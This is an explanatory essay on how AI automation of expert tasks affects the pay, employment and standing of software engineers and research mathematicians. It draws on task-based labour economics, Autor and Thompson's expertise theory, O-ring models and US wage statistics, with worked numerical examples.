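# The economics of automating expert work: mathematicians and software engineers

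## Tasks, jobs and what experts are paid for

The economics of automating expert work is the study of what happens to skilled professionals when machines take over some of their tasks and people keep doing the rest. It draws on labour economics research into the effects of computers and factory robots, and it has become urgent because AI systems can now write software and prove theorems. The machines' abilities alone are not enough to predict the effect on a profession. One that loses half its tasks to machines may shrink or grow, or its members may earn more while fewer people get in.

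Software engineers and research mathematicians are useful to compare because AI now does much of the technical work in both professions, but the work is funded differently. Companies build software to make money, whereas universities and public funders pay for most mathematics. An explanation that depends on customers buying more can therefore hold for software engineers but not for mathematicians.

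### Jobs as sets of tasks

A task is one activity within a job, such as writing a piece of a program, checking a proof or advising a student. A job, or role, is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Economists analyse work by task because technology rarely replaces a whole job at once, as the Toronto economist Gans observes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Employers, however, pay by the job. The radiologist in Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) reads X-rays, consults with patients, coordinates with other doctors and manages staff, and the hospital pays one salary for all of this. Some tasks stay in a job only because they are hard to hand over. For example, Autor and Thompson note in *Expertise* (2025) that professionals file their own travel receipts because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

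Task automation means that a machine does a task that a worker used to do. Augmentation means that a machine helps a person do a task better or faster. The same tool can augment an engineer who accepts suggested lines while typing and automate the coding for one who describes a program and reads the finished code. Automation can also look like augmentation. When software takes over a lawyer's document review and the lawyer spends the time on strategy, the lawyer seems augmented, but Gans points out that the change began with the automation of a task.

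Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do or speed up. It does not forecast job losses. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that exposure measures leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether anyone adopts the technology.

The effect of adoption depends partly on how customers respond to lower prices. The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose automation cuts the price of software by 10 percent. If customers buy 5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5 and they spend less on software. If they buy 20 percent more, the elasticity is 2 and they spend more, and some of the extra money can pay for people.

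### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Most current work on the subject builds on the task framework in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a range of tasks that either people or capital (machines and software) can perform. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, but also accounting, marketing and sales.

When a machine takes over a task, people lose the income that came with it, which is the displacement effect. Firms adopt the machine because it is cheaper, so output rises, and so does demand for people in the tasks that machines cannot yet do, which is the productivity effect. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect because it brings people back into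 production.

The mathematics is short. Line up all the tasks on a scale of length one, from N − 1 to N, in order of how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. Automation pushes I upwards. New tasks push N upwards, and the oldest tasks drop off the bottom. In the simplest version of the model, people's share of income equals N − I, so that

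total pay = value of output × (N − I).

In an invented example, an industry's output is worth 100, people do 60 percent of the tasks, and their total pay is 60. Automation then cuts their share of the tasks to 50 percent. If output stays at 100, total pay falls to 50, and output has to rise to 120 to bring pay back to 60. If new tasks raise people's share to 55 percent, output of about 109 is enough.

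Mediocre automation can harm workers more than brilliant automation, because it displaces them but saves too little money to create much extra demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such automation "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. Automation saves more when it replaces expensive labour, such as that of experts, but the experts themselves may not benefit. The framework describes the total pay of labour, so the extra demand may be for people in other occupations. It also does not determine how a change in total pay divides between wages and the number of jobs.

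Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the size of these forces in the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from changes in labour's share of income in each industry. They subtracted the part of each change that the prices of labour and capital would explain, then attributed any remaining fall to automation and any remaining rise to new tasks. If an industry automated tasks and added new ones within the same five years, the method captures only the net effect, so both forces may be larger than estimated. The method also assumes competitive markets, and growth in companies' power to set prices would look like automation. The estimates are good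 evidence that new tasks have offset automation for decades at a time, but that they are not guaranteed to do so.

### Why scarcity sets pay

The framework does not explain why one person's tasks pay four times as much as another's. Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who both make quick decisions to prevent fatal accidents involving people in vehicles and bystanders. In 2022, the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380 (Autor, 2024, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*). Controllers train for years, while most states require no formal training for guards, so most controllers could do a guard's job immediately but guards could not do a controller's.

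According to Autor, expertise earns a premium when it is both necessary for some goal and relatively scarce. Crossing guards do useful work but are not well paid, because many people can do it. Difficult skills can lose their premium too, as hand typesetting did when printers stopped needing it. *What makes new work different from more work?*, from the MIT Stone Center, explains that new kinds of work tend to pay well because few people yet have the skills, which makes those skills scarce relative to demand.

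An expert task is one that needs specialised knowledge and training which few people have. Whether a task counts as expert depends on the job. Autor and Thompson note that basic coding may be inexpert work for a senior engineer but the main expertise of a junior one. They also tried to measure an occupation's expertise by how specialised the vocabulary used to describe its tasks is. Occupations one standard deviation higher on this scale pay between 16 and 31 percent more, after allowing for education and broad type of occupation. This is a correlation, and rare words are an imperfect sign of rare skill, but the result fits the example of the controllers and the guards.

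When AI can perform an expert task, the ability to do it becomes less scarce, though the task remains as hard and as useful as before. Whether the expert's pay falls depends on what other tasks the job includes.

### What the two jobs contain

Coding is one of a software engineer's several tasks. The official US description of software developers lists analysing users' needs, designing each piece of a system, maintenance, testing and documentation, and adds that writing code "is not their primary responsibility". AI now does coding more completely than any of these other tasks, largely through agents, which are AI systems that carry out a long series of steps on their own.

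| Software engineer's task | What AI does in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | Suggests features and drafts specifications; people choose |
| Design | Designs small programs alone; engineers settle the structure of large systems |
| Coding | Does most of it where companies use coding agents |
| Testing | Writes and runs tests; people decide what counts as working |
| Review | Reads changes and flags faults; a person often gives final approval |
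| Operation | Traces failures and proposes repairs; people usually control changes to live systems |
| Dealing with users | Answers routine requests; people work out unclear or conflicting needs |

The change came faster in mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both in MIT's mathematics department, write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI systems can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They expect people to keep the job of formulating questions and ranking them by importance, though they allow that AI may eventually do this better too. Formal proofs have also changed checking. A mathematician or an AI system writes them in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

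| Research mathematician's task | What AI does in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Suggests questions; mathematicians decide which ones matter |
| Finding literature | Does most of the search |
| Conjecturing | Proposes conjectures and hunts for counterexamples, alongside people |
| Proving | Does it, including for some long-standing open problems |
| Checking | Writes formal proofs; people confirm that the formal statement is the intended one |
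| Writing | Drafts papers; people shape the explanation |
| Teaching | Tutors individual students; universities still rely on human teachers |
| Refereeing | Finds errors; people judge whether a result is interesting |
| Advising | Answers technical questions; people guide students and vouch for them |

In both jobs, AI is strongest at writing the program or proof. People keep more of the work of deciding what is worth producing and being accountable to others for it. Mathematicians also teach, which is a large part of their job with no counterpart in software engineering. Students, their families and governments pay for that teaching whether or not mathematicians prove any theorems.

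### Who employs them and what they earn

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about jobs and pay, splits mathematicians and software engineers across four categories. The job counts and mean pay in the table are for May 2025 and come from the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). They exclude the self-employed.

| Official US category | Jobs | Mean annual pay | Median annual pay |
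|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $135,980 |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | $105,170 | $100,390 |
| College and university teachers of mathematical science | 47,670 | $91,550 | $79,940 |
| Mathematicians | 2,030 | $129,260 | about $126,700 |

Developers must be writing most of the code themselves, because there are 18 of them for every programmer, even though the bureau describes them as designing software and working "closely with programmers, who write computer code". The split is still suggestive, because the category that the bureau defines by coding pays less. The bureau also expects the number of programmers to fall by 7.3 percent between 2025 and 2035 and the number of developers to grow by 10.2 percent, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which compiles the official projections.

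Businesses employ most developers. Companies in computer systems design and related services have 29 percent of the jobs, finance and insurance 11 percent, software publishers 10 percent and manufacturers 8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Many developers therefore write software that their employer uses but does not sell, although a bank or a car maker still has to recover the cost from customers. A tenth of developers earn less than $82,460 and a tenth earn more than $214,670. The bureau projects that employment of developers and testers together will grow 10 percent over the decade to 2035. Such forecasts are unsettled, as a year earlier the bureau had projected 15 percent for the decade to 2034.

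Only 2,030 people are officially classified as mathematicians. In 2024 the federal government employed half of them and state universities 17 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians*, which ties demand for them partly to federal funding. Most research mathematicians appear in the table as teachers, a category of 47,670 people that also includes those who teach but do no research. Pay for these teachers ranges from $49,180 or less for the lowest-paid tenth to $139,340 or more for the highest-paid tenth, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 25-1022.00*.

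The median developer earns 1.7 times as much as the median university teacher of mathematics. Developers typically need a bachelor's degree, while research mathematicians have usually spent several more years on a doctorate. If difficulty set pay, the mathematicians would earn more. Pay seems to depend a good deal on the employer. Among people officially classified as mathematicians, aerospace manufacturers paid a median of $179,630 in 2024 and state universities $62,090. Those groups are small and may differ in seniority, so the comparison is rough.

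University mathematicians are not paid by the theorem but receive a salary that covers both teaching and research. The money comes from sources that respond slowly to the price of proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch mention endowments given specifically for academic mathematics, which universities generally cannot spend on anything else, and a long habit of supporting pure mathematics for the knowledge itself.

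### What "value" can mean

The value of a role can mean its pay, the number of posts, how easily newcomers can enter, or the standing and satisfaction that the work gives. AI may raise some of these while lowering others. Pay may rise because a job has become harder to enter, which is good for the people already in it and bad for students hoping to join. Gans describes an engineer who hands documentation and routine debugging to AI and spends the time building a tool that the engineer enjoys working on. The engineer's pay may barely change. Mathematicians, by contrast, could keep their salaries but lose some of the standing that their profession has attached to being first to prove a result.

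There are three main views of how partial automation affects a professional role. The first is that automating the role's expert tasks lowers its value, because more people can then do what remains. The second is that the tasks left to people become more valuable, because they become bottleneck tasks, whose quality or speed limits the value of the whole output. The third is that the whole job will eventually be automated, so any gain to workers from partial automation is temporary.

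## The view that automating expert tasks lowers the value of the role

A job's hardest tasks keep most people out of it. On this view, experts owe their pay to that barrier, so a machine that takes over the hardest tasks can lower their pay even while it makes them more productive. Autor and Thompson state this view most precisely in *Expertise* and test it on four decades of American data. Their theory also predicts that experts gain when machines take over their easier tasks, so the effect on a profession depends on which tasks it loses as well as how many.

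### How the hardest task limits entry

The model ranks tasks by difficulty and workers by ability. A worker can do every task up to her own level and none above it. She must do all the tasks in her job that machines do not, and if she cannot do one of them, she produces nothing. She therefore qualifies for the job only if she can do the hardest remaining task. The O-ring model, which the next section explains, also ties a job's tasks together but has more optimistic implications.

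In symbols, a worker of ability e can hold a job whose hardest task has difficulty φ only if e ≥ φ. Once machines can do every task up to a level I, the condition becomes

max(e, I) ≥ φ,

so anyone can hold a job whose hardest task lies at or below I. Every job also keeps some simple tasks that any adult can do and machines cannot, such as greeting customers, so no job vanishes completely.

Autor and Thompson add a third effect to the displacement and productivity effects in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework. Automating a task makes the expertise it required redundant, which lets people without that expertise enter the occupation.

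In the formal version, machines take over the easiest expert tasks first and then progressively harder ones. As they do more of a job's supporting work, each worker produces more and pay rises. Once machines can do the job's hardest task, everyone qualifies for the job, newcomers enter, and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. Employment in the job stays flat while pay rises, jumps when pay drops, and then slowly declines.

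### A job with three tasks

The strict order of automation is a simplification. Autor and Thompson note that the same structure allows machines to take over tasks in any order. An invented example shows why the order matters.

Suppose 1,000 workers have abilities spread evenly from 0 to 10. A job consists of three tasks of difficulty 2, 5 and 9, each filling a third of the day. Only the 100 workers with an ability of 9 or more qualify. All of them hold the job, and they earn $60 an hour. The elasticity of demand for what they produce is 2, less able workers can earn $40 an hour elsewhere, and machines cost nothing.

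A machine now takes over the task of difficulty 9. The hardest remaining task has difficulty 5, so 500 people qualify. Each worker has more time for the other two tasks and produces 50% more. People keep entering the job as long as it pays more than $40 an hour, and their output pushes the price down. Entry stops when about 340 people hold the job at that wage. Employment has more than tripled, and the original experts earn a third less.

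If the machine instead takes over the task of difficulty 2, output per worker also rises by 50 percent, but the job still requires an ability of 9, so nobody new qualifies. The same 100 experts produce 50 percent more, the price falls by only 18 percent, and their pay rises to about $73.

| | Hardest task left | Average difficulty | People who qualify | People employed | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
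| Before automation | 9 | 5.3 | 100 | 100 | $60 |
| Machine does the 9 | 5 | 3.5 | 500 | about 340 | $40 |
| Machine does the 2 | 9 | 7.0 | 100 | 100 | about $73 |

A measure of exposure would treat the two machines as identical, since each does one task in three.

The example also shows a gap in the theory. In the model, removing simple tasks leaves the number of qualified people at 100, and the job shrinks only in comparison with jobs that have opened up. Yet Autor and Thompson's essay *Beyond Job Displacement* says that removing simple tasks "winnows out less expert workers". For employment to fall, something else has to happen. Perhaps some workers who coped with a mixture of easy and hard tasks cannot manage a full day of hard ones.

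### Measuring expertise from words

Testing the theory requires a measure of how much expertise each job's tasks demanded before and after computers spread. Autor and Thompson took task descriptions from two government catalogues, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 O*NET database. They combined these with pay and employment data from 1980 and 2018 for 303 occupations that cover nearly the whole civilian workforce.

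They scored the descriptions by their vocabulary. Specialists coin words for things they discuss often and other people rarely mention, so a word suggests expertise if it is rare and confined to a few subjects. "Elasticity" is a good sign of expertise because it nearly always concerns economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is a weaker sign because it appears in law, medicine and literature. The word frequencies come from a guide to the words in American school and college texts, in which "color" is almost 1,000 times as common as "luminance". Some rare words, such as "mop", describe simple things, so the scores also use a list of 3,000 words that fourth-grade pupils know. Each task's score is the average for its words, and each job's score is the average for its tasks.

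The same task is worded differently in the two catalogues, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then matched descriptions whose numbers were close. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating a keypunch machine and gained the task of entering data into computers.

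The scores predict pay, though less strongly than the essay suggests. In the paper's tables, the premium is 16 to 31 percent in the raw comparison, but about 7 percent in 1980 and 12 percent in 2018 after allowing for education and type of occupation.

### What happened to pay and employment

Most occupations' expertise changed by only a fraction of a standard deviation per decade. Autor and Thompson find that a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with pay growth about 1.8 percent higher over the decade and employment growth about 5 percent lower, compared with other occupations. After four decades at that rate, relative pay would be about 7 percent higher and relative employment almost a fifth lower.

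The number of tasks had a separate effect. When an occupation's set of tasks grew by 10 percent, pay rose by an extra 3.3 percent and employment by about 14 percent. More tasks raise both pay and employment because there is more work to do, whereas higher expertise raises pay but lowers employment because fewer people can do the work. This opposite movement is the best evidence for the theory, because pay and employment would fall together if machines simply reduced demand for workers.

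The effects are modest. Changes in expertise alone account for less than 4 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. The employment result comes mainly from the removal of tasks. The estimate for added tasks is in the same direction but too imprecise to be strong evidence.

These are correlations, and employers might reorganise tasks because pay or employment had already changed. To get closer to a cause, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which computers took over first because such tasks follow explicit rules. Routine tasks fell from half of all tasks in 1977 to less than a third in 2018. For each occupation, the researchers calculated how average expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks of 1977 had disappeared, a figure that later events could not influence. Pay grew about 5 percent more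 per decade in occupations where this predicted change was one standard deviation higher. Relative pay fell in occupations with a predicted loss of expertise and rose in those with a predicted gain.

The same test shows no detectable effect on employment across 300 occupations. The predicted effect appears, at about 16 percent per decade, only after the researchers drop four occupations in which employment collapsed: telephone operators and the operators of office machines, textile machines and lathes. They attribute the collapses to automation and foreign trade, and point out that the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. Dropping the four is reasonable for a test of this one mechanism, but their collapse is a reminder that automation can eliminate nearly all the jobs in an occupation, which is the outcome many professionals fear most.

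### Clerks and taxi drivers

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the contrast. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it in each job. Autor and Thompson report what happened next, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
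| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them to resolve discrepancies. Their pay rose by 39 percent and their employment fell by 32 percent. For inventory clerks, the routine tasks, such as computing prices and tracking stock, were the difficult ones. Scanners and inventory systems took these over and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do. Pay fell by 13 percent while employment grew by 175 percent. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but nearly a third less by 2018.

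Other explanations account for some of these changes. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. Online retail must also have raised demand for people to handle stock, regardless of how software changed the job. But higher demand would not explain why their pay fell, while the theory explains all four changes.

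Taxi drivers are a more familiar case, because satellite navigation made it unnecessary for them to know a city's streets. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson describes the result as "lower wages, but many more drivers". The number of drivers did grow sharply. According to Autor and Thompson's lecture slides of March 2026, employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs was 40 percent above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249 percent above it in 2018, an increase of about 150 percent in 18 years. Drivers' hourly pay did not fall, though. It rose more slowly than other people's, a relative loss of 5 percent according to the slides. Ride-hailing apps also spread in those years, attracting customers and getting around limits on taxi licences, so navigation cannot explain the whole increase in employment.

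Automation can also lower the expertise a job requires and later raise it. Inventory systems at Amazon removed most of the thinking from warehouse work. The company is now bringing in robots for the physical tasks, and Autor and Thompson expect that the remaining warehouse jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

### Mathematicians and software engineers

People have long had to prove new theorems to become research mathematicians. A doctorate requires original results, and universities hire researchers largely for their published proofs. Many more people can teach mathematics, follow a proof and explain it well than can find a new one. If AI finds the proofs, some of those people could do the rest of the job, and mathematicians would be in the same position as the taxi drivers.

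The argument holds only if proving was the hardest task in the job, but choosing problems that will turn out to matter may be a rarer ability. In the example's terms, automating a task of difficulty 9 lets nobody new into the role if a task of difficulty 9.5 remains. The two abilities are hard to distinguish in past careers, because mathematicians showed their judgement of problems mainly by solving them.

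The prediction of more employment also fits mathematics badly. In the model, newcomers find work because cheaper output attracts more buyers. Universities set the number of posts by their budgets and student numbers, so a larger pool of qualified people would mostly mean more applicants for each post. Salaries might hardly change while posts became harder to get and the people who held them lost standing. Universities could also keep requiring a doctorate after the job no longer needed one, which would protect people who already had posts. Autor and Thompson expect similar protection in medicine. They think that doctors' pay may fall as AI becomes able to diagnose, and that medical guilds will try to stop nurse practitioners from taking on the work.

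For software engineers, the dispute is about whether coding was the expert or the routine part of the job. Official statistics suggest it was routine, since the occupation defined by writing code pays less than the one defined by designing software. But many employers have selected engineers with timed coding tests, which suggests that coding was the expert part. Plenty of people can also describe a program they want but could never have written it.

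Autor and Thompson argue that the effect depends on the engineer. They write that AI takes over senior engineers' inexpert tasks, such as standard code and routine debugging, so their pay will probably rise as they concentrate on design and difficult problems. For junior engineers, whose main expertise was coding, the theory predicts lower pay and possibly more employment, as the field opens to people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill.

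This statement is about tools like GitHub Copilot, which began by suggesting code as an engineer typed. Coding agents now also do some of the work that senior engineers used to do. The prediction for senior engineers holds only as long as the tasks they keep are harder than the ones they lose.

Data on pay and employment could distinguish the two readings of coding. If coding was the expert part of the job, engineers' pay should fall and their employment should grow. If it was the routine part, pay should rise and employment should lag behind that of other occupations. A fall in both pay and employment would fit neither reading and would suggest that employers needed less of the engineers' work.

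### How far the past applies to AI

All this evidence ends in 2018, before generative AI. Computers at the time could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. Autor and Thompson stress that AI learns from examples and so acquires skills that nobody knows how to write down. In professional jobs, the rule-bound tasks that computers took over were mostly supporting ones, such as filing and standard reports, so the data include few professionals who lost their hardest tasks. The theory's prediction of pay cuts for experts is therefore based largely on what happened to clerks and machine operators.

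The Industrial Revolution is a closer parallel. Weavers, clockmakers and other artisans spent years mastering their trades, and factories destroyed the value of much of that skill. This shows that machines can devalue high expertise, but not how much AI will do so. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", and they note in their slides that the paper "predicts the past". The job-postings study by Klein Teeselink and Carey, covered in a later section, uses more recent data.

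Early evidence from freelancing is mixed. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. In the categories of work most exposed to AI, freelancers' education, experience and client ratings became about 8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, and their hourly rate became more useful. One would expect this if expertise had become less scarce. But demand in those categories fell by about 7 percent, whereas the theory predicts more employment. This account of the paper is second-hand, and freelancers on one platform may differ from salaried professionals.

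The measure of expertise is also weakest for scientific and technical work, which matters most to this comparison. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that it tends to understate the expertise of such work, because catalogues describe it with combinations of ordinary words like "analyze", "test" and "develop". The data also don't fully match the model, because they record the average difficulty of a job's tasks, while the model depends on the hardest one. In the example, removing the task of difficulty 2 raises the average from 5.3 to 7 but leaves the entry requirement unchanged.

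The results also don't show that existing experts took pay cuts. Average pay in an occupation can fall because existing workers earn less than before or because less skilled newcomers join at lower pay. Autor and Thompson found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to separate the two.

The theory also assumes that demand is elastic. This makes the erosion argument more striking, since experts lose even though customers want much more of what they produce. It also makes the hopeful half of the theory more fragile, because losing the easy tasks helps experts only when customers want much more of their work. If the elasticity in the example were 0.5 instead of 2, removing the easiest task would also cut pay from $60 to $40, because the 100 experts would produce 50 percent more for customers who wanted little extra.

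This view may also overestimate how many newcomers would qualify. Automating a task opens the job to them only if the machine does the task reliably or they can tell when it has failed. Someone who cannot write a proof may be unable to tell that a formal statement differs subtly from the theorem a colleague wanted. "Young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence," Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. As long as people must check the machine's work, and checking takes the same training as doing the task, automation leaves much of the barrier to entry in place.

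### More jobs, lower pay and new expertise

Even where the erosion argument holds, a profession that loses value for its present members can become more valuable to everyone else. People who spent years acquiring a skill lose out when the work no longer requires it, but total output rises, customers pay less and more people can enter the occupation. Autor and Thompson see this as an opportunity in health care, where nurses with AI could bring diagnosis to rural areas that struggle to attract specialists. The theory gives no reason to expect mass unemployment among experts, and Autor and Thompson do not expect it in the near term. They are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

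New tasks can also restore the scarcity that automation removes. In Autor and Thompson's data, adding expert tasks to an occupation raised its pay at least as reliably as removing inexpert ones. About three quarters of the tasks that occupations gained between 1977 and 2018 were abstract, meaning that they call for problem-solving and judgement. Around 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that had not existed in 1940. Autor and Thompson therefore reject what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is a limited amount of new expertise to master. One of their examples is the "forward deployed engineer", a software job in which an engineer builds systems alongside the customer. American statistical agencies did not recognise the job before 2025.

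However, new expertise often rewards different people. Displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers. Engineers and mathematicians may be better placed, because some of the new tasks, such as specifying what an AI system should build or confirming that a formal proof establishes the intended theorem, draw on what they already know. Companies will pay for those tasks if the result sells, but for mathematicians the decision lies largely with public funders. Public spending has created demand for new skills before. According to the MIT Stone Center, the construction of American war plants in the 1940s seems to have moved local workers into better-paid jobs that required more expertise.

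## The view that the tasks left to people gain in value

In Autor and Thompson's theory, an expert whose hardest task is automated faces competition from people who could not have done the job before. A more optimistic view is based on how tasks depend on one another. If one bad step can ruin a product, better work on the other steps makes the remaining human step more important. Whoever does that step well may earn more, even after machines have taken over most of the job.

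### Why one bad step can ruin the rest

The idea comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), in which Kremer wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because its O-rings, a type of seal, malfunctioned at the temperature of the launch. Kremer noticed that much ordinary production can fail in the same way. For example, a company with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing.

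He describes production as a series of n tasks. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives on average when she performs it. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of making the product worthless, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. If B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, then, leaving out capital,

expected output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

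Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, small differences compound. If ten tasks are each done at a quality of 0.95, the product keeps about 60 percent of its full value, and at 0.99 it keeps about 90 percent. Workers who are 4 percent better at each task therefore produce about 50 percent more. Hiring extra people does not close the gap, since Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

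Skill at one task is also worth more when the other tasks go well. Raising one of ten tasks from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 2.5 percent of the full value if the other nine are done at 0.95, and 4 percent if they are done perfectly. Kremer concluded that firms with good workers will bid the most for other good workers. Autor applied this reasoning to machines in 2015, writing that when automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the passage.

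### One worker with a fixed number of hours

Kremer gives each task to a different worker, but Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give all the tasks to one worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a task, she spends the freed time on her other tasks and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. For example, a manager who no longer does the scheduling can prepare more carefully for a difficult negotiation.

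The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A job has n tasks and the worker has h hours. The quality of a task equals the hours she spends on it multiplied by her productivity, a. If machines do k of the tasks at quality q and she divides her time equally among the rest,

output = qᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In an invented job with four tasks, let a × h equal 4. Without machines, a worker does each task at quality 1, and output is 1. When machines do k of the tasks at quality q, output is qᵏ × (4/(4 − k))⁴⁻ᵏ. In this example, the machine is clearly worse than the worker, with a quality of 0.6.

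| Tasks the machine does | Her quality on each task she keeps | Output when machine quality is 0.6 | Machine quality above which this step raises output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 0.13 | 4 |

Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the model, and the example reproduces all of them. One is that comparing people and machines task by task gives the wrong answer about what to automate. Such a comparison would leave this machine unused because it is worse than the worker at every task, yet giving it two tasks raises output by 44 percent. Giving it a third would reduce output, because she now does her two remaining tasks at quality 2. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview with the podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb explained that each task a machine takes over makes the remaining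 ones harder to automate, because the person can concentrate on fewer tasks. To improve on her at the last task, the machine needs a quality above 4, the level she reaches when she does only that task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures overstate displacement in jobs of this kind because they simply add up tasks.

Employers can also automate several tasks at once rather than one at a time. Suppose the machine's quality is 1 and renting it costs 1.4 per task, measured in units of the worker's original output. Output after rent is 1 with no tasks automated, 0.97 with one and 1.2 with two, so the employer loses money by automating only one task but gains by automating two. If machine quality improves gradually, the employer automates nothing until quality reaches about 0.97, then automates two tasks at once. A profession may therefore be close to a large change even if little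 has changed so far.

Pay can rise under partial automation. The worker in the example produces 44 percent more with the 0.6 machine, so her employer can afford to pay her more. Her skill also becomes more valuable. Doing two of her tasks 10 percent better would have added 0.21 to output before automation, but now adds 0.30 because the improvement applies to a larger total.

### When extra time does not help

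The example is a simpler version of the model that Imas describes. Its machines are free except in the calculation with rent, whereas in Gans and Goldfarb's model the firm pays for each task it automates. The example also treats all four tasks as equally important and the machine as equally good at each.

These results depend most on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. Suppose instead that quality grew with the square root of time, so that doubling the time on a task improved it by only 41 percent. The 0.6 machine would then lower output to 0.92 if it did one task and to 0.72 if it did two, so the employer would not use it. The quality needed to replace the worker at her last task would fall from 4 to 2.

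Some tasks also have a limit on how well they can be done. In Kremer's version, quality cannot exceed 1 because a product cannot retain more than its full value. Another month of work cannot make a correct proof more correct, though it may make the explanation clearer. The focus mechanism should be strongest for open-ended work, such as designing a large system or guiding a doctoral student, where more attention keeps improving the result.

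Seth Benzell, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that people can always use extra time to do better work. A doctor who no longer diagnoses may still have a poor bedside manner. Goldfarb replied that doctors would spend more time with patients, but accepted that different people might be better suited to that job. He expects professions to reorganise around the remaining tasks in the long run. The human task can therefore gain value without benefiting the people who used to hold the job.

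Doing one task can also keep a worker good at another. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, models jobs in which people learn from related tasks. In the model, automating the first few related tasks changes output very little, because workers still do some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks machines cannot do. An engineer who reviews code, for example, may need to keep writing some.

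People also don't always spend free time where it is most useful. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This!*, studies workers who put unpaid time into tasks they enjoy. Employers can set a minimum time for each task but cannot stop people from exceeding it, so employers have a reason to automate an enjoyable task just to limit the time spent on it. Mathematicians are an obvious case, since many entered the profession because they like proving things, and universities let them decide how to use their research time.

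### Deciding, executing and delivering

The O-ring model does not identify which tasks will remain human. For software, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, offer an answer. They describe the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what belongs in each layer:

- **Decide:** framing the problem, specifying requirements, setting priorities and planning.
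- **Execute:** designing and writing the code.
- **Deliver:** testing, verification, integration with other systems, deployment and maintenance.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI compresses only the middle layer, and that better AI alone will not overcome the obstacles to automating the other two. They also give evidence that companies have blamed AI for layoffs that had other causes, and they expect most other professions to be safer than software engineering, where few regulations slow AI adoption.

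According to Fortune (2026), Narayanan told a machine learning conference that execution was only ever about a third of the job. If so, AI that wrote code instantly would shorten a project by a third, and a team could produce at most 50 percent more. He also said that the work around execution is "arguably expanding", because projects are easier to start when building costs less. Each new project needs someone to decide what it is for and someone to keep it running.

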